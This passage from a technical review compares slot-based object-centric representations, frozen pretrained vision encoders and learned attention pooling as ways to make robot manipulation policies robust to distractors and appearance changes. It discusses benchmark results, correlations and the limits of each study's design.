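On the real robot, slots clearly outperform DINOv2. With new distractors, they succeed in 27% of trials, or 37% after pretraining on robot video, while DINOv2 succeeds in 6%. Each real-robot figure comes from 48 trials, so 6% is about three successes and 27% is about thirteen.

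Part of that lead existed before distractors were added. In the original scenes, the policy using COCO slots succeeded in 48% of trials, about 20 points more than the DINOv2 policy. Adding distractors lowered both success rates by a little over 20 points. The DINOv2 policy lost far more relative to its original success rate, but the experiment does not show that slots cancel the effect of clutter.

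On MetaWorld, the ranking under distractors is reversed. The COCO slots score 21%, 18 points below the DINOv2 features they were computed from and 44 below Theia. Under changed textures and lighting, the same slots beat both by about 20 points. So grouping patches into objects helps a lot when surfaces look different but can hurt when the scene contains more objects, which is the case that matters most here.

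Chapin and colleagues suggest that Theia does well because one of its source models is CLIP, which matches images with text and might help the policy discount irrelevant patches. If so, Theia's advantage comes from recognizing objects. But Theia scored only 6% with distractors on the Franka arm, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

### How stable are these comparisons?

An earlier version of the benchmark, *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), reported the same 21% for COCO slots in MetaWorld with distractors, but only 11% for DINOv2. DINOv2 rose to 39% in the 2026 results, putting it ahead of slots, while the figures for Theia and ResNet-50 did not change. One possible reason is the form of the DINOv2 features. The later study used the dense grid throughout because it did better than the single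 global vector, while the earlier one lists both forms. The 28-point change in the DINOv2 baseline is larger than the gap between DINOv2 and slots in either version.

The 2025 benchmark also tested a version of ACT on a different real robot, a low-cost SO-100 arm. With distractors, Theia scored highest at 32%, the same as without them, and the four slot models scored between 18% and 28%. Each model had ten trials on each of five tasks, so the gap between 32% and 28% is only two trials and Theia's lead means little. The drops in score are more informative. The strongest slot model, which learned from robot video and tracked objects over time, fell from 72% to 24% with distractors but only to 58% under new lighting.

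The 2026 study also includes a baseline that cuts out objects with a supervised segmentation model, Segment Anything (SAM), and describes each with DINOv2 features. It failed to learn usable policies, and the researchers left it out of the robustness tests. However, they had put it at a disadvantage by letting it encode each object's appearance but not its position, which they considered fair but which left out information a policy needs to reach for an object. Slots do carry position, because the transformer's patch features contain it.

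Chapin and colleagues themselves call the missing position information a severe handicap, along with masks that flickered between frames and a model too slow for reactive control. The flicker and the delay are real drawbacks of running a segmenter on a robot. But the failure provides almost no evidence about whether learned slots are better than explicit masks, and policies that take prompted masks as input have to be judged on separate evidence.

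### When a distractor lands in the cup's slot

To find out why distractors hurt performance, Chapin and colleagues looked at which patches each slot attended to as they added clutter to MetaWorld scenes. The slots for the background and the robot arm hardly changed, but distractor features leaked into the slots for the target object or the gripper, which the researchers call slot merging.

The attention formula makes such leaks likely. Because each patch's weights add up to 1, the module cannot discard a patch, and a new object has to go into some slot. If the red kettle from the coffee example covers eight patches and no slot is free, all eight may join the cup's four in one slot. The slot is the mean of its patches, so it would be one third cup and two thirds kettle. A policy reading a grid of patch tokens would still have four clean cup tokens among the 196. This may be why DINOv2 beat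 the slots built on it, but it doesn't explain why the same slots did better on the real robot.

More slots should reduce merging. Chapin and colleagues froze the encoder pretrained on robot video, ran it with 4, 7, 10, 14, 16 or 20 slots, and trained a separate policy for each setting. Success among distractors was 34% with four slots, 46% with the usual ten, and 60% with twenty.

Performance in uncluttered scenes, however, fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with the larger numbers. When there are more slots than objects, the module splits objects into pieces, and the policy must learn which of many vectors to act on. At twenty slots, distractors made almost no difference. On these figures, twenty slots are the better choice only if more than about half the scenes the robot encounters contain distractors, and 60% is still below Theia's 65%.

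Chapin and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the policy, which has difficulty filtering a larger set of vectors. The encoder may also contribute, because it was trained to divide scenes among ten slots but run with twenty. Retraining it at each setting would separate the two explanations. They propose adapting the number of slots to the scene and adding a way to select among them, since more slots keep the kettle out of the cup's vector but don't stop the policy from responding to the kettle.

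### Does better separation give better control?

On the simulated PickCube task, Li and colleagues found that a policy using slots succeeded in 55.0% of trials, compared with 32.6% for one using a global vector. All the encoders in that comparison also received the target position, taken from the simulator and projected into each camera image. Without this input, the slot policy succeeded in only 31.0% of trials, about the same as the global-vector policy with it. Some slots did settle on the marker that showed the target, so the scene was already divided in a useful way, but giving the policy the position directly still raised its success rate by 24 points.

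On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the same design succeeded in 5.3% of trials. In 144 of 200 episodes, the robot never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the arm, which hides the cube from one camera as it closes in. Their slot encoder processes each image separately, so it retains no information about an object that is no longer visible.

Further evidence comes from world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. A planner can use one to compare the predicted results of many action sequences and carry out the best. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether cleaner slots lead to better plans. They saved a slot encoder at several stages of its training, built a world model on each version, and used each model to plan how to push a T-shaped block into place in PushT, a two-dimensional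 task. Planning success rose with how well the slots separated the objects (a correlation of 0.96), then levelled off once separation was good. The correlation does not show that better separation caused the improvement, because a more fully trained encoder may be better in other ways too.

In a simulated cube task the gains levelled off much earlier. Neither the slots nor the usual measure of their quality takes account of which objects matter to the task. The measure covers the whole scene, so the large, easily segmented robot arm dominated the score, and the small cube the task depends on contributed little.

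Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the colours, sizes and shapes in the scene, and in PushT they also added an object absent from training. The slot model was the most robust overall. But DINO-WM, a world model that predicts DINOv2 patch features without slots, was comparably robust, while the performance of a model trained from scratch with a single global vector dropped sharply under several of the changes. The researchers conclude that the frozen pretrained features are probably the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. That weakens the case for slots themselves, though Chapin and colleagues found that slots clearly outperformed DINOv2 under changed textures and lighting when a policy imitates demonstrations.

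The planner in this study also shows what equal treatment of slots means in practice. It prefers actions whose predicted slots $\hat{z}_k$ come closest to the slots of a goal image:

$$J = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{z}_k - z_{k,\mathrm{goal}} \rVert_2^2$$

Every slot has the same weight $1/K$, so if a slot held the kettle, matching the kettle to the goal image would count as much in the planner's objective as matching the cup.

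Good separation in a still scene may also break down when things touch. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model that describes each object by its position, size and appearance, using latent particles, a technique related to slot attention. By a measure of perceptual similarity, the model reconstructed images as well as or better than DreamerV3, a leading world model that doesn't represent objects separately. Yet policies that learned by trial and error inside it reached the cube and then struggled to grasp and lift it, and did worse than policies trained with DreamerV3.

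Ferraro and colleagues tracked the object descriptions around 39 moments of contact. The cube's description began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it, although the cube itself had not changed. They suspect that this drift disrupted the policies. The evidence is thin, with two training runs per method and no experiment that removes the drift, but the fault resembles slot merging, because a neighbouring object alters the vector that should describe only the cube. The fault could arise in every manipulation attempt, since the gripper always has to approach its target.

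### Choosing which slots to keep

*SlotVLA* (Hanyu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter meant to remove irrelevant slots to a vision-language-action model. The encoder divides the scene into 16 or 24 slots. A small network scores each slot's relevance by comparing it with the words of the instruction, and only the four highest-scoring slots go on to the part of the model that chooses actions.

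Hanyu and colleagues added boxes, masks and object identities to LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and marked the objects that each task description mentions. For an instruction to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, these are the robot, the bowl and the cabinet. The filter learned to reproduce these marks and the slots learned from the boxes and masks, so both depend on labels. The marks can also miss objects that matter to the task, such as a bottle that stands in the way but is not named in the instruction.

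The full model also has 16 to 24 relation tokens, which describe how the objects and the gripper relate. The table compares it with OpenVLA, a standard VLA that reads 256 visual tokens. Each figure is the success rate over 200 trials.

| LIBERO subset | OpenVLA | SlotVLA without filter | SlotVLA with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| Object | 70% | 91% | 91% |
| Spatial | 72% | 60% | 60% |
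| Long | 56% | 12% | 31% |

The filter raised success on two subsets and made no difference on the other two. Even with the filter, the model did poorly on the long tasks, where scenes can draw from a set of up to 29 different objects and four slots may not cover everything a task needs.

These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of irrelevant objects, because the relation tokens read the full grid of patches as well as the four chosen slots. Information about a discarded bowl can still reach the policy through them. In a stripped-down version without relation tokens, where this can't happen, the filter raised success from 76% to 90% on the Object subset, left Goal at 77%, and lowered success by four or five points on each of the other two subsets.

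*STORM* (2026) uses language earlier, to guide how the slots form. A standard text-processing library extracts the nouns from the instruction, the system adds "robot arm", and the slots form around these terms. Nobody has to mark relevant objects by hand for this step, but whoever writes the instruction still supplies the information about relevance from outside the slots.

### No nuisance object in the demonstrations

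None of these studies put a distractor in the demonstrations and then moved or removed it. Chapin and colleagues tested with distractors that were absent from the demonstrations, and the world-model studies mostly varied appearance.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) made the closest attempt in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* In their simulated demonstrations, the robot had to push or pick up a red cube with other objects present. But the simulator randomized the positions, shapes and colours of those objects in every episode, so they did not predict the expert's action, and training favoured a policy that ignored them.

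Under those conditions, slots worked well with distractors in unfamiliar colours. On the pushing task, success fell from 69% to 55% with slots and from 88% to 26% with R3M, an encoder pretrained on videos of people. Unlike R3M, the slot encoder had trained on the demonstration images, including their clutter, which gave it an advantage that has little to do with slots. Neither encoder solved the hardest task, placing the cube in a bin.

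The LIBERO scenes used for SlotVLA may unintentionally contain nuisance objects. All ten tasks in the Goal subset share one layout, so the position of an irrelevant object could help predict where the target is. But the tests used the same layout, so a policy that relied on the wrong object would not have scored lower for it.

Slots would at least give OREO better units to drop at random than image codes. In the closest experiment, Nazirjonov and colleagues trained their world model to predict hidden slots from the rest. Without joint readings as an extra input, hiding one of the four slots during training lowered planning success in PushT from 84.7% to 72.0%, and hiding two lowered it to 34.0%. Their model predicted objects, not an expert's actions, so the result may not carry over to imitation. A direct test would need only the coffee demonstrations, a slot encoder that separates cup from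 bowl, and a second round of trials with the bowl somewhere else.

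## Segmentation ability of pretrained encoders as a predictor of robustness

A developer who does not want to train a slot encoder can freeze an existing visual encoder instead. Chapin and colleagues found wide gaps between encoders in their tests, so the choice matters a great deal. Finding the best one normally means training and running a policy with each candidate, so a quick test that identified robust encoders beforehand would save a lot of work.

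In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) proposed a test to predict a policy's robustness from how well its pretrained encoder's attention outlines objects in ordinary photographs. The test needs neither a robot nor further training. In their experiments, the score predicted how well policies coped with new lighting, new textures and added objects. Later studies only partly support this finding.

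### Fifteen encoders on ten tasks

The comparison covered ten vision transformers and five ResNets, an older type of network without patch tokens. Four of the fifteen came from work on robot control, including R3M and two versions of MVP. MVP learns by masked autoencoding, reconstructing the hidden parts of an image from the visible ones, and much of its training data is video of people handling objects. Most of the other encoders learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs.

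Burns and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small two-layer network on top of it, using ten demonstrations per task. Five tasks came from FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where the robot opens a microwave or turns a knob. The other five came from MetaWorld and included hammering a nail and opening a drawer. Training on each task with three random seeds and two camera angles gave 60 policies per encoder. They then tested each policy, without retraining, with changed lighting, with changed textures, and with one, three or nine household objects added to the scene. The study took about 9,000 simulated evaluations.

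R3M and VIP, both encoders made for control, did very well in the scenes they had trained on. In altered scenes, however, the best encoder made for control ranked only seventh, and the average success rate of the smaller version of MVP fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. More data did not guarantee robustness either. DINOv2 learned from about a hundred times as many images as the original DINO but did worse in both familiar and altered scenes.

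### Comparing attention with an object's outline

A vision transformer computes one extra vector alongside its patch tokens. This class token gathers a summary of the whole image by taking a weighted mean of information from the patches. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. In head $h$, the weight on patch $i$ is

$$a_{h,i} = \frac{e^{q_h \cdot k_{h,i}/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot k_{h,j}/\sqrt{d}}}$$

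where $q_h$ is computed from the class token, $k_{h,i}$ from the patch, and $d$ is their length. In some encoders, DINO above all, the weights in the last layer are high on the main object and low elsewhere, and they follow its outline quite closely. This is emergent segmentation, because nobody gave the encoder any masks during training.

To put a number on it, Burns and colleagues averaged the last layer's weights over the heads, enlarged the result to the size of the image, and turned it into a yes-or-no mask. They compared this mask with outlines that people had drawn for PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. The Jaccard index divides the area that two masks share by the area that at least one of them covers:

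$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a cup covers 20 patches, the attention mask covers 25, and 15 patches are in both. Together they cover $20 + 25 - 15 = 30$ patches, so the index is $15/30 = 0.5$. A mask covering all 196 patches of the image would have an index of $20/196 \approx 0.10$.

The index doesn't distinguish between missing part of an object and including something else. A mask that covers ten of the cup's twenty patches and nothing else also scores 0.5, although a robot could probably still find the cup from half of it. Attention that spills onto a neighbouring kettle seems more dangerous. The photographs also look very different from a robot's workspace, so using the test to predict robustness means assuming that an encoder that outlines a dog on a lawn will also outline a cup on a cluttered counter.

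### What the index predicted

Across the ten vision transformers, a higher Jaccard index went with higher success in the altered scenes. The relationship was strong both for the values themselves and for the rank order of the encoders. Three more familiar measures did worse:

- **Success in the training scenes** went with success in the altered ones overall, but it missed collapses like that of the smaller MVP.
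- **ImageNet accuracy**, the share of photographs that a simple classifier labels correctly from the encoder's features, was a poor guide for vision transformers.
- **Shape bias**, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else, showed little relationship for vision transformers, though it looked promising for the ResNets.

The comparison of the Jaccard index with ImageNet accuracy and shape bias was slightly uneven, because the latter two require a trained classifier and five of the encoders had none available. Three of those five were vision transformers trained by masked autoencoding, including the MVP model that collapsed. The correlation for the Jaccard index therefore covers ten vision transformers, while those for the other two measures cover seven. Correlations tend to be stronger when the data include extreme cases, so the extra encoders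 may account for some of the index's advantage. Success in the training scenes is the fairer comparison because it was measured for every encoder.

Added objects are the hardest test for the idea, because an encoder that is good at finding objects might also be good at finding irrelevant ones, an objection Burns and colleagues raised themselves. They found that the encoders with the highest index kept the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew. But an encoder can keep the highest success rate partly because it started with the highest. DINO beat R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of change except distractors in MetaWorld. Burns and colleagues attribute this exception to the high initial success rates of the encoders made for control, and note that success rates fell less for several self-supervised vision transformers than for R3M and VIP as objects were added.

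### Ten attempts to pick up a screwdriver

The only physical test compared two encoders of the same size: MoCo-v3, which has a high segmentation score and was trained on ImageNet, and MVP, which was designed for control. Burns and colleagues initialized ACT's image encoder with each one and trained the policy on 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver. When they moved the screwdriver to new positions and changed the direction of the light, the MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in 40% of trials and the MVP policy in none.

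With ten trials each, that is four successes against zero. If the two policies were equally good, all four successes would go to the same policy by chance about 9% of the time. The failures are more informative. The MVP policy reached for the wrong place, whereas the MoCo-v3 policy reliably found the screwdriver but often missed the right point to grip. This fits the idea that segmentation helps a policy locate its target. The trials had no added distractors, so they do not test robustness to them, and the two encoders differ in both data and training method, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

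### Does segmentation cause the robustness?

Something else about an encoder's training could produce both good segmentation and robust policies. The most obvious candidate is augmentation, which means randomly altering training images. DINO and MoCo-v3 learn to give similar features to different versions of one photograph, altered in ways that include colour shifts and blurring. MVP was trained without augmentation. An encoder that has learned to ignore colour changes should cope better with new lighting, whether or not its attention outlines objects. Burns and colleagues attribute DINO's emergent segmentation to its augmentations and training objective, and conclude that the choice of augmentations matters more than whether an encoder learned from labels.

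Augmentation is a less convincing explanation for the distractor results, since recolouring an image does not add new objects to it. Segmentation ability could plausibly help directly. If a policy reads a single summary vector that draws mostly on the main object, a new object at the edge of the scene contributes little to it. Testing this would require changing how well one encoder segments while keeping the rest of its training the same. Comparing finished encoders cannot isolate segmentation in this way, and ten encoders, several of them closely related, provide few points for fitting a trend.

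Even if better segmentation did cause robustness, it would not help with the cup and the bowl, because outlining both objects does not show which one matters. FrankaKitchen happens to contain a version of this problem. The simulator moves the whole kitchen at the start of each episode, so the fixtures keep the same distances from one another, and a policy could learn to find the microwave door from the position of a cabinet. The tests changed how the kitchen looked and added objects to it, but they never moved the cabinet relative to the microwave, so relying on the cabinet would not have lowered a policy's performance.

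### Varying the pretraining data

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, removed some of the differences between encoders by training their own, all with the same architecture and on 241,000 images each. They varied only the training method and the source of the images: ImageNet, where most photographs show one or two objects; COCO, with about seven objects per photograph; pictures from the web; and first-person video.

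They then froze the encoders and trained policies on 13 simulated tasks from FrankaKitchen and MetaWorld. DINO and a related method, iBOT, gave the best results among existing methods, mostly when pretrained on ImageNet. When they were pretrained on COCO's busier scenes, both their policies and their ability to segment objects were worse. Segmentation ability and policy success had a correlation of 0.72, so segmentation accounted for about half of the variation in success.

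This supports the earlier finding on a better-controlled set of encoders, with two qualifications. The score was more lenient because it used the attention head that best matched each object instead of the average over heads. Wen and colleagues also measured success in ordinary scenes without added distractors, so their correlation concerns general usefulness for manipulation more than robustness.

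They also built SlotMIM, an encoder meant to find objects even in busy scenes. iBOT sorts image patches into 8,192 learned categories, much as OREO sorts them into codes. With so many categories, each captures a fine pattern, and a single object is split across many of them. SlotMIM uses 512 or 1,024 categories, requires a patch to keep its category when the image is cropped or recoloured, and pools the patches of each category into a slot. Training then makes slots more similar when they show the same thing in two versions of an image. The slots are used only to train the encoder, and the policy still takes patch tokens as input.

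SlotMIM outperformed the existing methods with every source of images. With 241,000 images, it also beat MVP and a similar encoder, each trained on more than a million. This comes closer to an experiment on segmentation, because the new training was designed to improve it. However, the full version beat a version without the new losses both at segmentation (a Jaccard index of 43.9, against 39.3) and at recognising ImageNet photographs (46.2% accuracy, against 27.7%), so either gain could explain the better policies.

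The link also failed to hold when SlotMIM was trained on larger collections of ordinary photographs. Its segmentation improved, but its manipulation results got worse. Wen and colleagues suspect that the encoder had started to discard fine visual detail that a robot needs for grasping. Their best manipulation results came from training on 1.28 million frames of first-person video, from which SlotMIM learned to pick out parts of objects instead of whole ones. This plausibly helps a robot that has to grip a cup by its handle, but an index based on the outlines of whole objects does not measure it.

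### Predicting the state of the scene

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, looked for a predictor that works in more than one environment. They propose that a useful encoder should preserve the information a simulator stores about a scene, including the position, orientation, size and material of each object, the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the position of its gripper.

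To test an encoder, they average its features inside a box drawn around each object:

$$u^i = \frac{1}{|b^i|} \sum_{p \in b^i} \phi(x)_p$$

Here $\phi(x)_p$ is the feature vector at location $p$ of image $x$, and $b^i$ is the box around object $i$. A single linear layer then predicts the object's properties from $u^i$. Another predicts the lighting and the robot's pose from the average feature vector over the whole image. The encoder's score is its mean accuracy over all these properties, with the accuracy for each property rescaled so that the worst encoder gets 0 and the best gets 1.

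They compared this score with six alternatives, including segmentation, on nine encoders. The table shows how five of the measures correlate with the success rate of policies trained on each encoder. SimplerEnv, a simulator built to resemble real robot set-ups, has separate tasks for two robots.

| Environment | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Segmentation | Depth estimation | State prediction |
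|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.59 | −0.91 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| RoboCasa | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | −0.66 | 0.63 | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | −0.25 | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.48 | 0.69 |
| Average | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.75 |

On average, segmentation ability had no predictive value. It predicted well only in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen environment, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the precise object localisation that its tasks require. They also single out RoboCasa for the large difference between its training and test scenes. The original claim was made under that condition, so the RoboCasa result may be the most relevant of the four.

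The two studies also measured segmentation differently. Dong and colleagues trained a small network to predict masks from the frozen features, using correct masks from the simulator, to test whether the features contain enough information to separate objects. The Jaccard index used by Burns and colleagues measures whether the encoder's own attention already separates them, and an encoder that does well on the first test can easily do poorly on this one.

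With only nine encoders, all such correlations are fragile. Shape bias had a correlation of −0.91 with success in MetaWorld and 0.63 with success on the Google robot's tasks, and it is hard to believe that both reflect a real effect of shape bias. The correlations for state prediction were at least consistent. In a test of five encoders on two tasks, the state prediction score in simulation also had a correlation of about 0.7 with success on a physical arm.

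Limiting the segmentation score to the target objects and the gripper did not clearly improve its correlation with robustness, which fell from 0.69 to 0.62 in MetaWorld and rose from 0.76 to 0.77 in RoboCasa. An encoder that represents the whole scene well is apparently a good choice even if the task needs only part of it, perhaps because the policy can learn which part to use.

The other result comes from an intervention in which Dong and colleagues trained five encoders to predict the scene's state while learning the MetaWorld tasks. Success rose by 3 to 7 points compared with training on the tasks alone. This is better evidence of a cause than any correlation between finished encoders, but the method requires a simulator or some other source of correct state labels.

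Encoder abilities other than segmentation are also candidate predictors. *Thoughts and Lessons on Using Visual Foundation Models for Manipulation* (2025) reports that, across eleven encoders, the ability to reconstruct edges and predict keypoints correlates strongly with manipulation success.

### Twenty encoders and no reliable shortcut

The broadest comparison so far is *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang et al., November 2026), which trained the same kind of policy on 20 frozen encoders. Each policy learned all 12 tasks in one suite, controlling either a simulated humanoid in RoboCasa kitchen tasks or a pair of simulated arms in RoboTwin tasks.

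They then collected the encoders' published results on standard vision tests. Three of these tests measure segmentation, and none correlated significantly with success. On PASCAL VOC, the rank correlation was 0.10 for RoboCasa and −0.43 for RoboTwin. On ADE20K, a set of densely labelled scenes, it was 0.10 and −0.02. Only nine of the 20 encoders had published scores. With nine, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation.

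DINOv3 segments ADE20K better than its predecessor, DINOv2, at every matched size, by 1.7 to 6.4 points. Yet policies using DINOv3 succeeded 19 to 22 points less often on RoboTwin. They also scored 1 to 9 points lower on RoboCasa, though the smallest gaps may be noise, because retraining with other random seeds changed DINOv2's score there by up to 4 points. On a physical two-armed robot, policies using DINOv2 succeeded in 49.7% of 300 trials and those using DINOv3 in 41.0%.

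None of this directly repeats the 2023 experiment. Published segmentation scores come from networks trained to produce masks, not from attention maps. RoboTwin also routinely randomises clutter, lighting and textures during training, so it measures how well policies learn with distractors present, whereas Burns and colleagues measured what happens when clutter appears for the first time.

The third reason is that these policies don't use the class token. They take all the patch tokens as input and learn their own attention over them, so it matters less what the encoder's summary vector focuses on. They also need the separate patch tokens, since success with DINOv2 on RoboCasa fell from 32.3% to 9.9% when Liang and colleagues replaced the tokens with their average. Emergent segmentation may therefore still be a useful guide for policies that use a single summary vector, but many newer policies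 no longer do.

State prediction also looks more weakly related to policy success here than in Dong and colleagues' work. The better an encoder's features revealed the robot's pose, the more its policies tended to succeed, with rank correlations of 0.39 on RoboCasa and 0.62 on RoboTwin. Neither correlation remained significant after correction for the number of measures tested. But this test covered only the robot's pose, not the full state of the scene.

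The best single predictor on RoboTwin was an action test, in which a small network sees two images taken 16 steps apart and predicts how the robot was told to move. The network's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy success on RoboTwin but only 0.47 on RoboCasa. Training policies on only the five encoders that did best in this test would have come within half a point of the top result on RoboTwin. On RoboCasa, five encoders picked at random would have done slightly better on average than the five chosen by the test.

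Rankings of frozen encoders also do little to predict performance when the encoder is trained along with the policy. On RoboTwin, joint training nearly closed the gap between DINOv3, which rose from 30.4% to 48.6%, and DINOv2, which rose only from 49.4% to 51.6%. All five encoders that Liang and colleagues trained this way produced better policies, but the features of four became less useful for locating the task's object. Training kept the information that helped predict the expert's actions but lost some of the information about the scene.

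## Attention learned from the demonstrations alone

An encoder may give the cup and the bowl separate patch tokens, but something still has to determine which tokens affect the action. One option is to have the policy learn a weight for each image region from the same imitation loss that trains the rest of the policy, without labels for the relevant objects.

### VIOLA: a detector proposes regions and the policy weighs them

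*VIOLA* (Zhu, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) starts from a pretrained region proposal network, the part of an object detector that draws boxes around likely objects. It keeps the 20 highest-scoring boxes in simulation and 15 on a real robot. Each box becomes a token that encodes its contents and position. Three more tokens describe the whole image, the view from a camera on the gripper, and the robot's joints. A transformer takes the tokens from the last ten time steps, plus a learned vector called the action token. The action token collects information from the others through attention, and a small network turns the result into an action.

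The table gives success rates in three simulated tasks, first in familiar scenes and then with new distractors. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a memory of past images, and the patch version of VIOLA replaces the boxes with a regular grid.

| Task | OREO | BC-RNN | VIOLA with patches | VIOLA with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 39% → 26% | 63% → 47% | 71% → 59% | 88% → 74% |
| Stacking | 13% → 6% | 28% → 14% | 71% → 41% | 71% → 39% |
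| Kitchen | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6% → 11% | 84% → 73% |

VIOLA led BC-RNN by an average of 45.8 points across these conditions and two others (moved objects and a shifted camera). On a physical robot with 50 demonstrations, VIOLA made coffee in 60% of trials, while BC-RNN always failed.

The comparison also tests OREO on manipulation, which its developers had only proposed doing. OREO beat plain cloning at sorting (38.7% against 25.1%) but not at stacking (13.3% against 14.9%), and neither method ever completed the kitchen task.

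Compared with patches, the boxes mostly made the policy more competent. They did not make it more robust to distractors, which lowered both versions' success by about 13 points in sorting and 30 or more in stacking. Random erasing, a simple augmentation that fills a small rectangle of a training image with noise, raised sorting success among distractors from 62.0% to 74.4%, and success with objects in new places from 38.6% to 68.3%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that without erasing, the policy had overfitted to the boxes' positions in the demonstrations.

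### A trainable query over frozen patches

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, dropped the detector and added learned attention to a frozen encoder. Many policies take only the encoder's class token, or the average of its features. Attentive Feature Aggregation (AFA) replaces that summary with a weighted mean:

$$\mathrm{AFA}(q, F) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V$$

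Each row of $F$ holds the features of one patch. The action loss trains the query $q$, a vector of length $d_k$, and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, but not the encoder. The softmax runs over patches, so the patch weights sum to 1. With a vision transformer, AFA uses twelve parallel heads, each with its own part of the features.

The query is the same for every image, so in each head the score of a patch with features $f_i$ reduces to $f_i \cdot w$, where $w = W_K q^\top / \sqrt{d_k}$. Each head therefore learns one direction in feature space and gives the most weight to the patches whose features have the largest component along it.

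Suppose a head gives each of the cup's four patches a score of 5 and the other 192 patches a score of 0. The cup then gets $4e^5/(4e^5 + 192) \approx 76\%$ of the weight, compared with 2% in a plain average. If the red kettle covers eight patches of table and its patches also score 0, the cup keeps its 76%. Slot attention can't leave the kettle out in this way, because it assigns every patch to some slot. But if the kettle resembles the cup closely enough for its patches to score 5, the kettle gets 60% of the weight and the cup gets 30%.

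Two older pooling methods work differently. Spatial softmax turns each feature channel $d$ into a probability map $s^{(d)}$ over the image and outputs the map's mean position:

$$\hat{x}^{(d)} = \sum_{i,j} s^{(d)}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \hat{y}^{(d)} = \sum_{i,j} s^{(d)}_{ij}\, y_i$$

If a channel responds equally to a cup at $x = -0.5$ and a kettle at $x = 0.5$, its output is 0, a point on the empty table between them. The method also keeps every channel, even those irrelevant to the task.

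TokenLearner computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each location with a small convolutional network $\phi_m$ and a sigmoid $\sigma$, and then averages over the whole $H \times W$ grid:

$$T^{(m)} = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} A^{(m)}_{ij} F_{ij}, \qquad A^{(m)} = \sigma(\phi_m(F))$$

Tsagkas and colleagues say TokenLearner did poorly in their tests because averaging discards information about position and because TokenLearner's weights depend on the current image, which makes them unstable in altered scenes. The second reason is weak, because AFA's weights also depend on the image, through $F$.

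### Fourteen encoders and two robot arms

The simulated tests used seven vision transformers and seven ResNets on ten MetaWorld tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. Tsagkas and colleagues trained each policy five times and then changed the lighting or the tabletop's texture. They added no objects in simulation, although some of the 30 textures had vivid patterns.

In familiar scenes, AFA raised average success only slightly, from 63.1% to 66.4%. In altered scenes, it was the best of the four options for eleven of the fourteen encoders and tripled the success rate for several of those. It did not help CLIP or a transformer trained to classify images, both of which learned from whole-image objectives. For R3M, TokenLearner did slightly better than AFA. Encoders trained to fill in masked patches gained the most, probably because that training gives individual patches more useful features.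 Spatial softmax did slightly better than AFA in familiar scenes, but in altered scenes it did worse than the encoder's plain output for all but three encoders.

AFA's gains might have come from the trainable parameters it adds. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, an earlier account of the method, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this by enlarging the ordinary policy network until it had as many parameters, but it still did not perform as well as AFA. AFA brought little benefit on only one task, opening a drawer, which requires no fine control of the gripper.

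New distractors appeared only in the physical trials. Using DINOv3 features, a low-cost SO-101 arm learned from 60 uncluttered demonstrations to put a small blue box into a can. The researchers then scattered up to seven everyday items around the scene. They ran 20 trials per condition and gave half a point for picking up the box and another half for placing it in the can.

| Score on the box task | Familiar scenes | New distractors |
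|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 alone | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| DINOv3 with AFA | 85.0% | 75.0% |

This gap is too large to be noise. A second test, in which a KUKA arm pushed an object across a table, gave a similar result. With added objects or changed lighting, success fell from 80% to 0% without AFA and rose from 80% to 100% with it, but there were only 16 trials across all the altered scenes.

These trials compare AFA with a baseline that uses a single summary vector, so they do not show that AFA beats a policy that takes all the patch tokens and learns its own attention over them. Such policies are not always robust. The transformer that Chapin and colleagues trained on DINOv2 patches did badly among distractors, and ACT, which also has learned attention, did badly among Chavan and colleagues' look-alikes. The kettle example suggests that AFA would have trouble with look-alikes too, but the distractors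 in its trials were assorted household items, so they did not test this.

### Attention mass and attention entropy

Tsagkas and colleagues also looked for properties of the attention maps that go with success in altered scenes. They measured two on the expert demonstrations, for the vision transformers only. Attention mass is the share of the weight that falls on a set $R$ of task-relevant patches, here the robot arm and the objects it handles. Attention entropy measures how widely the weight is spread:

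$$\text{mass} = \sum_{i \in R} a_i, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Spreading the weight evenly over 196 patches gives an entropy of 5.3. In the example where the cup gets 76%, the entropy is 2.9.

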